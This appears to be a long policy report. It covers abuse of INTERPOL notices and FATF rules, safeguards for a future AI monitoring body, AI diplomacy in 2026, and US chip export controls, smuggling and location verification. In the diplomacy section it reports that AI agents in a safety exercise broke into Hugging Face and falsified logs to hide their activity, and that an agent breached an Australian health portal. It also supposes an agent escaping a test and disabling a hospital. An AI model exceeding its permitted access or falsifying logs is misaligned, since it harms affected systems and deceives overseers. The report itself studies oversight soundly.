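Each member of INTERPOL has a national central bureau, usually a division of its police. If the country's authorities want somebody who has gone abroad, the bureau can ask INTERPOL's General Secretariat in Lyon for a red notice, which is a request for other members to find the person and, where their law allows, arrest them pending extradition. A task force of lawyers and police officers checks the bureau's request. If it approves, INTERPOL sends the notice to every bureau and adds it to the databases that police and border guards search. National police forces ran about nine billion searches in 2025, according to The Standard's *Beyond geopolitical divides* (2026). Each country decides how to respond to a red notice, since it is not an arrest warrant. Some detain the person at once, while others treat the notice only as information.

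A bureau can also send a diffusion, an alert that goes directly to the countries it chooses. INTERPOL's *Compliance and review* explains that other bureaus receive a diffusion for a wanted person by email, with a warning that INTERPOL has not authorised it, before the task force has finished checking it. If the task force later refuses the alert, INTERPOL asks the recipients to update their national databases, but it has to rely on them to do so.

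Article 3 of INTERPOL's constitution forbids "any intervention or activities of a political, military, religious or racial character". Governments pursuing political opponents therefore usually allege fraud, embezzlement or extremism, as the law firm Friling Law describes in *How To Challenge Politically Motivated And Abusive INTERPOL Red Notices* (2026). Reviewers consider the charges, the person's status, the requesting country's record and the political context to decide whether a case is predominantly political or criminal. This is difficult to judge from INTERPOL's headquarters in Lyon, since an invented fraud charge can come with the same paperwork as a real one.

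The reviewers also have little time for each notice. The task force has a staff of 45, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Reform on paper*, which draws on a report by the democracy group Freedom House. INTERPOL published 19,568 red notices in 2025, which is about 435 per staff member, or roughly two every working day. This doesn't count diffusions, refused requests and the older notices that the task force also reviews.

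### Forty-three months in a Moroccan jail

Idris Hasan, a Uyghur campaigner, left China in 2012 and settled in Turkey. After police in Istanbul began questioning him, he set out through Morocco for Amsterdam, where he hoped to claim asylum. In July 2021 police at Casablanca airport detained him on a red notice that China had requested. INTERPOL cancelled the notice in August, apparently after receiving new information, but Hasan spent 43 months in jail, according to *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* (Tatlow, 2026).

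Morocco had continued the extradition case after the notice was gone, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, which cited the Epoch Times, an outlet strongly hostile to the Chinese government. The UN's Committee against Torture found that sending him to China would breach the convention against torture. Morocco released him in February 2025, and he now lives in Canada. China says it follows INTERPOL's rules.

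INTERPOL deleted the notice within weeks. By then it had led to Hasan's detention and revealed his location to the Chinese authorities, and the two governments could deal with each other directly. A deletion stops cooperation through INTERPOL's channels but does not affect the criminal case in the country that requested the arrest.

An alert can harm people even if they are never arrested. Igor Pestrikov left Russia with his family after refusing in 2022 to sell metal products to buyers chosen by the government. JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026), which summarises a BBC investigation, reports that he could not rent an apartment for the two years that a diffusion against him was active. Banks may also close a listed person's accounts, and the person often learns of the alert only at a border.

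### Complaining to the Commission

Anyone who suspects that INTERPOL holds a file on them can complain to the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files. INTERPOL's General Assembly elects the Commission's seven members. The Commission first asks the General Secretariat whether a file exists. It then questions the bureau that supplied the data and decides whether the data comply with INTERPOL's rules. It should answer a request to see data within four months and a request to delete them within nine, but it often misses both deadlines.

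The Commission's chair and vice-chair explain in *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara* (2025) that the Commission cannot decide whether somebody is guilty, or even whether the facts that either side presents are true. A person with a convincing alibi may therefore lose. The European Criminal Bar Association, which represents defence lawyers, complains in *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026) that applicants usually learn how the government answered them only when they receive the final decision, even if the government did not object to their seeing its answer. This is hard to defend, since INTERPOL is immune from lawsuits in national courts largely because the Commission is supposed to offer a fair alternative.

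In 2024 the Commission accepted 2,586 requests for examination, up from 975 in 2017, according to Red Notice Law Journal's *INTERPOL's CCF annual activity report for 2024* (2026). About 60% of the files it examined for deletion broke INTERPOL's rules. The rate of abuse among all notices can't be inferred from this figure, because people with strong cases are more likely to complain and the figure includes cases in which a bureau failed to cooperate. In the harder cases, which the Commission decides in session, 65% of the files complied with the rules.

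INTERPOL's task force refused or cancelled 2,462 notices and diffusions in 2024, 54% more than in 2023, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of Interpol Red Notices issued*. The law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis, in *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024*, counts 194 that broke the neutrality rule and 111 that broke Article 2, which commits INTERPOL to the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Most of the 2,462 had other defects, such as missing information.

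INTERPOL refused 483 of 23,716 wanted-person alerts in 2021, or 2%, according to a defence of the organisation in Euronews (2023). Its defenders see this low rate as a good sign, but it could mean either that nearly all requests were honest or that reviewers missed most of the dishonest ones. Figures for each country would help to show which, but INTERPOL told Tatlow that its data rules prevent it from publishing them.

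### Better checks, and ways around them

INTERPOL has made substantial reforms. It created the task force in 2016 and gave the Commission a new statute in 2017. Members voted to give the Commission more money in 2024, and since March 2026 people have been able to file complaints through an online portal. Under a rule adopted in November 2025, the General Secretariat must tell the Commission within 45 days whether it is processing data on an applicant. In 2024 this step alone sometimes took six months, according to *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026).

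The same meeting also weakened oversight of the more than 28 million messages that members exchange each year over INTERPOL's secure network. The Commission may now read them only if it learns of a possible violation or a recipient gives permission, and the General Secretariat has faced a similar restriction since 2024. Bromund and colleagues conclude that the messages are effectively free from oversight. In January 2026 the BBC reported, from leaked files, that countries were using these messages to trace people abroad instead of requesting a notice that the target could challenge. INTERPOL replied that some of the accusations were based on misunderstandings or factual errors. If the BBC is right, closer review of notices has shifted some of the abuse to messages that the reviewers can't routinely read.

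Another change may slow urgent cases. The Commission must now wait for the General Secretariat to finish any compliance check of its own, which has no firm deadline. Bromund and colleagues worry that someone detained and facing extradition could wait too long for the Commission to block the data, although it is not yet clear how strictly INTERPOL will apply the rule.

INTERPOL can check a persistent offender's requests more closely or suspend its right to make them. It put Russia under closer control in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, but quietly dropped some of the measures in 2025, according to the BBC. Davies writes in *How Russia games Interpol to target Ukrainians* that people have challenged at least 700 Russian notices over the past decade and the Commission has struck down about 400, though he is a barrister who represents such people. Tajikistan, with only ten million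 inhabitants, had the third-highest number of notices in force in 2024. It has never faced the stricter controls, according to la diaria's *Alerta roja para los opositores*. For these governments, L in the earlier deterrence formula is close to zero, because a government that loses a notice usually loses nothing else.

INTERPOL's powers have grown. At an assembly in Hong Kong that began on 30 November 2026, its members voted 114 to none to make the silver notice permanent. This notice asks other countries to trace a suspect's assets. The Hong Kong government's *Crime asset alert goes permanent* (2026) reports that in a pilot of nearly two years, members issued more than 300 silver notices and diffusions covering assets worth $2.5 billion, and traced or identified over $55 million (about 2%). Ben Keith, a lawyer who handles INTERPOL cases, told Tatlow that the silver notice has fewer checks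 than the red notice and is harder to remove, so a wrongly listed person could go bankrupt before anybody corrects the mistake.

The assembly also approved a plan to connect national border and police systems to INTERPOL's databases for real-time checks, according to ABC Color's *Interpol aprueba en Hong Kong un marco unificado para acelerar la captura* (2026). This should help police catch more fugitives, but it would also send a false alert to more border posts before anyone reviews it, unless corrections are sent just as quickly.

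### The grey list

The G7 countries set up the FATF in 1989 without a founding treaty. It has only about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 Recommendations, most of them through regional bodies. In a mutual evaluation, officials from other countries visit a state, grade its laws against each Recommendation and judge whether the system works in practice. A country that does badly usually has about a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF can put it on a public "grey list" with an agreed plan for fixing the problems.

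The grey list carries no formal sanctions, but banks and investors may respond to it by demanding more paperwork from customers in a listed country, charging them more or ceasing to deal with them. South Africa's evaluation, published in 2021, rated it non-compliant or only partially compliant on half of the Recommendations. The FATF listed South Africa in February 2023 and removed it in October 2025, after the country changed its laws and enforcement.

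One of South Africa's worst grades was for Recommendation 8, on non-profit organisations. The FATF had adopted the rule in October 2001, after the 11 September attacks, to stop terrorists from raising or moving money through charities. South Africa's government responded to the grade with a bill that would have made every non-profit register with the state. After protests, parliament limited the requirement to non-profits that work or give money abroad. Even a government with no wish to silence anyone had a reason to regulate too much, because a gap in the law would lower its grade, while a burden on harmless charities probably would not.

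A government that wants to silence its critics can use FATF's standards as a respectable excuse. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law, officially about the financing of weapons of mass destruction, that allowed the interior ministry to suspend association staff facing terrorism charges. Turkish prosecutors bring such charges widely, including against journalists and human rights lawyers. The Turkish civil-society centre STGM says in *Financial Action Task Force (FATF) Updated Recommendation No. 8* that national rules based on the Recommendation have harmed civil society organisations in many countries, including Turkey, and that the collection and distribution of aid are the worst affected.

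In 2021 the FATF began studying the unintended consequences of its standards. According to the FATF's *Mitigating Unintended Consequences*, the study examined whether the standards led banks to drop whole groups of customers, shut people out of finance or contributed to the suppression of non-profits and human rights. A coalition of non-profits says this took years of campaigning. In November 2023 the FATF acknowledged in *Protecting non-profits from abuse for terrorist financing* (2023) that countries had misapplied and misinterpreted Recommendation 8 and placed disproportionate measures on non-profits. The revised recommendation calls for measures proportionate to risk and covers only some non-profits. New guidance included examples of bad practice for the first time, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates best practices on combating the abuse of NPOs* (2023).

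The revision should help governments that had misunderstood the rule. In *Plenary approves revision of Recommendation 8 and new best practices*, the Global NPO Coalition on FATF welcomed the change but pointed out that it will do less about governments that misread the rule on purpose. *FATF's Recommendation 8*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, gives a mixed assessment of the new wording and notes that the FATF had already tried once to solve the problem by rewording the rule. There is little evidence that governments now treat non-profits better. The current round of evaluations began only in 2024 and will take years, so most countries have yet to receive a grade under the revised rule.

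### Abuse that enters through the members

INTERPOL and the FATF have influence only because members supply information and act on the results, and a member can abuse either step without controlling the headquarters. Keeping the headquarters weak limits what anyone who captured it would gain, but it doesn't prevent this kind of abuse. China made the accusation against Hasan, and Morocco jailed him. Turkey applied the FATF's rule to its own citizens. Spying through UNSCOM took the resources of a superpower, but Tajikistan can use INTERPOL as easily as the United States can.

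Both systems also do work that would be hard to replace. INTERPOL's *International fugitive hunt leads to 85 arrests* (2025) reports that in six months of 2025, investigators from 17 countries worked on 184 high-priority cases and arrested 85 people wanted under red notices. Expelling every repressive government from INTERPOL would give murderers and fraudsters more places to hide. The case for the financial system is weaker, since INTERPOL's secretary general, Valdecy Urquiza, says that 99% of criminal assets worldwide still go unrecovered.

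Nobody knows how common the abuse is, because many alerts never become public. Freedom House documented 11 political uses of red notices or diffusions in 2025, according to *INTERPOL abuse identified in latest Freedom House report* (2026), by the law firm Peters & Peters. If only 2% of the red notices published that year were political, they would affect nearly 400 people. INTERPOL is probably still worth having, but that doesn't excuse how long it took to protect people from political alerts. It was founded in 1923 and didn't introduce specialised legal review of alerts until 2016. The FATF also took 22 years to publish examples of how not to apply Recommendation 8.

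### What an AI monitoring body would need

Members of an AI monitoring body might report suspicious chip purchases or undeclared training runs, and other members might respond by blocking sales or closing cloud accounts. A repressive government could then accuse the company that hosts an exiled newspaper of running a forbidden model, and rely on foreign suppliers to shut the company down.

The simplest protection is to avoid collecting data about individuals. Enforcing a limit on large training runs requires records of chips, buildings and electricity, but seldom the names of engineers or users. Worldwide surveillance of individuals would remove this protection. When a member makes an accusation, the body's own staff should check it before other members see it. Because these checks take time and a violation may take only a few months, inspectors could start work immediately, with any penalties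 delayed until the review is finished.

An independent panel would need the power to suspend an alert on the day a complaint arrives, and access to every message that members send through the system. It should also show the accused the case against them before deciding. If customs offices and cloud companies consulted a central list instead of keeping copies, a deletion would take effect everywhere at once.

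Experience with Recommendation 8 suggests that the agreement should also list measures it does not require, such as licences for ordinary programmers or the closure of research groups that criticise the government. Evaluators should mark a country down for excessive rules as well as for missing ones. This would make it harder for governments to blame the agreement for their own repression, though it would not stop a determined government from repressing people.

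The body overseeing an AI agreement should publish how many accusations each country makes and how many fail, and suspend a member's right to make them after a fixed number of serious abuses. INTERPOL argues that publicity about its own corrective measures could damage police cooperation, and an AI body would find it even harder to discipline a member whose data centres it needed to inspect. States would probably accept automatic suspension more readily if it were written into the founding agreement, before any of them had a case to defend.

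## The diplomacy of 2026: what states have agreed to and what they refuse

At the start of December 2026, no international body could inspect an AI data centre or penalise a government for what happened inside one. Groups of states had signed two non-binding declarations on frontier AI, and the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about accidents. The diplomacy gained urgency after a break-in in July. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) built with OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the American state broadcaster.

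### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint declaration at the UN General Assembly, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
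- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

Counts of the signatories differ. The original list has 22 names but covers 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

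The declaration does not bind anyone, create an agency or define the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Its demand for mandatory testing also depends largely on governments that did not sign, because the leading developers are American and Chinese. The signatories could keep untested models out of their own markets, as Aguirre urges in *Statement* (2026) on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. That would give companies a commercial reason to accept tests, but it would not stop them from training a dangerous model and using it in their own countries.

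Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, and to make developers liable, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. His proposal is a good answer to accidents like the one at Hugging Face, but it would do little to reassure the American and Chinese governments about what laboratories in the other country are doing.

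### What the UN can do

The UN set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The panel can advise governments but has no inspection powers. On the day of the Call, it warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the Call, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. He also asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to world leaders.

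On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, Aguirre reports. The Council can impose binding obligations, but the United States and China could each veto them. The General Assembly could create an institution by majority vote, though it could not oblige any state to admit inspectors.

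### The Paris Call

France hosted a second meeting on 9 November, which produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The first signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings.

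ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers also promised to build ways of shutting their models down, and that governments planned confidential channels for whistle-blowers and agreed to study a mechanism for international cooperation. The leaders of Britain and Japan and the US Treasury secretary also took part, but their countries are not listed as signatories.

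The two official English versions of the Paris Call differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits it, which may be only a drafting slip. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

### A line between Washington and Beijing

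President Trump's visit to Beijing in May helped to bring AI into the two countries' strategic talks, according to Fudan University (2026). In September he received President Xi Jinping in Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the terms from a White House fact sheet. The two governments established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and planned another exchange by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.)

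On 10 November, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

It is unclear when either government would have to use the incident channel. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in India's Tribune, compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Both sides then knew what a nuclear incident was, but there is no agreed definition of an AI incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling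 each other. He thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Such a channel could be useful even without verification. Suppose an American agent escapes from a test and disables a Chinese hospital. A quick message could help Chinese engineers stop it and persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. But a government that had ordered one could send the same message, so Beijing would want evidence, such as the agent's logs. Sharing them might reveal how the agent works or which software flaw it used, which is a smaller version of the transparency–security trade-off. Triolo says whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

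### An unwritten promise about military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions. No written statement released after the talks includes this agreement, VOA reports. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi did make the much vaguer statement that AI should always remain under human control.

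The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two descriptions of the agreement that Bessent gave in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing its own target, but the second might not. Neither version defines involvement. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in five seconds is involved, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

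Checking the promise would require access to military command systems, which neither country is likely to allow. The promise may still hold in the cases that matter most, because both leaders have their own reasons to keep control of their armed forces. But the United States is expanding military autonomy. On 30 September its secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

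### Why neither leader has accepted a limit

Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. After Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, Frudd reports. Bessent argues that the US should stay ahead because Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks and better American models are the best defence. If nobody can verify a limit, a leading country that stops advancing may give up that defence and get nothing in return. But China can make the same argument, and each American advance gives it another reason to hurry.

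Xi told Trump in September that both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. This commitment to governance would not require China to slow down. The Tribune suggests that Beijing is happy to take the moral high ground while conceding nothing on capability. China also has a less cynical reason to refuse a slowdown. A freeze today would leave the United States ahead, much as the sequence of steps the United States proposed in 1946 would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb. American restrictions on China's access to chips would make a freeze even harder for Beijing to accept.

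Other states worry that the two powers will eventually write rules for everyone. India, which hosted an AI summit in February, argues that governance must not make the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it permanent. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supports more technical cooperation but has stressed that states may choose different ways of overseeing models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement when his country holds the G20 presidency in 2027.

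### What the developers have offered

Some developers have asked for more restraint than their governments have. They include the supporters of the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed slowing down. Their companies could also benefit from a slowdown, since it might preserve their lead over smaller competitors. But *AI needs trust*, from the Australian think tank Lowy Institute, argues that a company that slows down alone risks losing its place, and calls for a collective agreement.

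In late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal oversight. The White House gave deadlines after meeting the companies on 3 December. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also promised to publish a plan for technical controls to stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways.

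The accord at least sets dates by which outsiders can see whether the companies have kept their promises. Its audits might also produce records that international inspectors could later compare with a company's declarations. But Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an auditor hired by Google, and the accord doesn't limit how large or capable a model may be.

### How many states are enough?

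An agreement to limit training would need far fewer members than the NPT, at least at first. It would have to include the United States and China, which have the leading developers, as well as the governments that control the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment and those that host very large data centres. At a rough guess, that is between ten and twenty governments. Some of them, such as the Netherlands, Germany and the United Arab Emirates, have signed the Call. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, is not a UN member, and Beijing would resist any arrangement that treated it as a state.

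An agreement can cover almost all of the world's compute and still leave enough outside it for several large training runs. The hundred-day training run described earlier used 10,000 chips. If the world had ten million such chips and the agreement covered 99% of them, the remaining 100,000 would be enough for ten such runs at once. If they were all in one country, that country's absence from the agreement would matter more than the absence of a hundred countries with no large data centres.

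Better algorithms would gradually increase the number of members needed. If they halved the necessary compute each year, a system that now takes 10,000 chips would take 1,250 after three years, and many more countries would have that many chips. Members could slow this by refusing to sell chips to outsiders, but they could not easily recover chips already sold.

A deal between the United States and China alone would cover most frontier development today, and it would be easier to negotiate than a global treaty. The NPT began with an understanding between two superpowers. But companies could move training to a third country, and anyone who had already downloaded a capable model could keep modifying it. The two powers might also secretly forgive each other's violations.

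A two-power incident channel also leaves out other countries that an accident may harm. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. Under the September terms, the United States would not have to warn Australia about such a breach, or even share what it had told China. An incident-reporting system therefore needs nearly universal membership much sooner than a limit on training does.

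### What could bring in the rest

An AI agreement could offer its members access to advanced models, computing power and help with testing, just as the NPT offers civil nuclear technology. The Call already asks that all regions have access to expertise and evaluation. Access to a model over the internet would be safer than handing over its weights, because the supplier could cut off a violator. But a government that came to depend on the model might fear losing access over an unrelated dispute.

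Trade terms would work best if the United States and China applied them together. The chemical weapons treaty's trade restrictions were effective partly because so many suppliers belonged to it. If the United States refused to sell chips to a country outside an AI agreement, China might offer its own to win an ally, and the United States might do the same if China refused. The Tribune describes this competition as leverage for India, which could use it to shape the definitions of an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before the two powers settle them.

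Smaller states could also help with verification. The Lowy Institute argues that countries without frontier laboratories would make more credible inspectors, because they have no companies to favour and could make little use of a rival's secrets. It proposes Australia, which hosts 21 monitoring stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but admits that Beijing would not see an American ally as neutral. An Australian inspector might pass secrets to Washington, so China would probably want inspectors from countries it trusted on the same team.

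Australia also rescued that treaty in 1996 by taking it to the UN General Assembly after a single state blocked the text in negotiations that required consensus. But the treaty cannot come into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. An AI agreement could avoid part of this problem by taking effect once the governments of the leading developers and main chip suppliers had joined. The United States and China could still block it by staying out, but most other countries could not.

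## Tracking AI chips and finding hidden data centres

The United States restricts other countries' access to AI compute without a treaty. It has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and its own officials and courts check compliance and punish breaches. These controls are the closest thing to working enforcement in AI, although smugglers have evaded them to move hundreds of thousands of chips.

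### Why one country can control the supply

The production of AI chips depends on a handful of companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The chips need fast memory, which comes mostly from South Korea, and the factories need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the finest circuits. ASML has restricted sales of its most advanced machines to China, according to the Finnish research institute BOFIT (2026).

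Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the American "foreign direct product" rule can also apply to goods made entirely outside the United States, with no American parts, if their makers relied on American technology, software or equipment. The US government can therefore forbid a Taiwanese company from shipping a chip to China.

China cannot yet replace the chips it loses to export controls. Its leading chipmaker, Huawei, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI. But each new restriction gives China another reason to build its own supply chain, and the controls will be much less effective if it succeeds.

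### The rules in force

In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began judging applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026). The new rule caps shipments of a product to China at half the volume shipped to American customers (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

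Chinese companies could still rent banned chips in other countries, especially Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that rented chips supply about 24% of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The Commerce Department had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export.

The department changed its position with a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), which quotes the official text. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while the department collects comments. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same limit covers companies from Russia, Iran,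 North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes. Most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, whoever the data centre's customers are.

A chip's processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100, the 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its processing performance is roughly 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s; UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* reports 750. The rule applies well below the frontier, since 750 chips running at the speed assumed in the earlier examples could perform 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a hundred days, less than a tenth of the 10,000-chip run.

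It also covers chips already installed in data centres, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators with large Chinese customers have until February to get a licence or drop those customers. If a data centre's operator will not identify its customers, the department presumes that the supplier knew about a forbidden use. Such a presumption is useful to any verifier because it attaches a consequence to withholding information.

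The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had asked Congress for a law giving it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. Congress could remove the doubt by passing such a law.

### Who benefits from the controls

The Commerce Department may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Those countries had no vote on the rule and may suspect that it serves American business. Mint reports that data centres in Southeast Asia that lose their Chinese tenants are looking for American ones and may have to cut prices to attract them. Buyers headquartered in the United States need no licence in the five listed countries, although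 Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that they must report monthly.

The United States has also used its export controls as leverage. In November 2025 it suspended a rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year, and in exchange China suspended export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion* (2025). No international mandate limits what the United States may use its controls for, so this isn't strictly misuse of oversight. But without such a limit, another government would have little reason to trust that a control it accepted for the sake of AI safety wouldn't later be used as leverage in a dispute about minerals.

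### How many chips get through

*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first started with indictments and news investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. The researchers reduced that total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up, assuming that investigators had detected about a quarter of the smuggling. This gave 530,000. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each handled, and gave 700,000.

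The two results are reassuringly close, but the detection rate is a guess based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other estimates are not fully independent, so they provide less support than they seem to. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its method for counting resales.

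Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain most of the difference, since a smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs but can declare the goods honestly on arrival in China.

### Dummy servers and missing chips

In the largest prosecution, several employees of the American manufacturer Supermicro are accused of diverting $2.5 billion worth of its servers through a front company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, at least $510 million worth ended up in China. Mint reports that an American export officer visited a warehouse in December 2025 to check on the company's servers and saw dummies with stickers peeled from the real ones. The case is ongoing. In a smaller case, involving the company Hao Global, a plea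 deal indicates that 1,776 chips reached China.

Investigators have also looked into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. *US-Chip-Exportregel* (2026) reports that American officials confirmed a criminal investigation in November, but mentions no charges. The gap resembles the "material unaccounted for" that nuclear inspectors report, but measurement error can't explain it because chips can be counted.

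The United States had only eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, including one for all of Southeast Asia. It expects to have 20 by the end of 2026 and perhaps 65 a year later. More officers would raise the chance of detection but would do less to increase the penalty. Smugglers often buy through shell companies that disappear after a shipment, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Penalties have little effect on such a company (L in the earlier deterrence formula is close to zero), so prosecutors have to find the people behind it.

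### Timing a chip's reply

AI chips would be much harder to smuggle if they could prove their location. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described one method to the publication Transformer. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the round trip takes.

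Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond. Suppose a chip's owner says it is near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark server in Singapore. If the server receives the chip's reply after 6 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km of Singapore. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther from the server, but cannot make a distant chip seem close.

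Chips that are where they should be can still fail this test when the network is slow. If a chip is disconnected, the verifier cannot tell whether it is broken, in storage or in China. The test also depends on the secret key inside each chip, because anyone who extracted it could use a computer in Malaysia to respond in place of a chip in China. The test does not show who is using a chip, so a cluster in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it.

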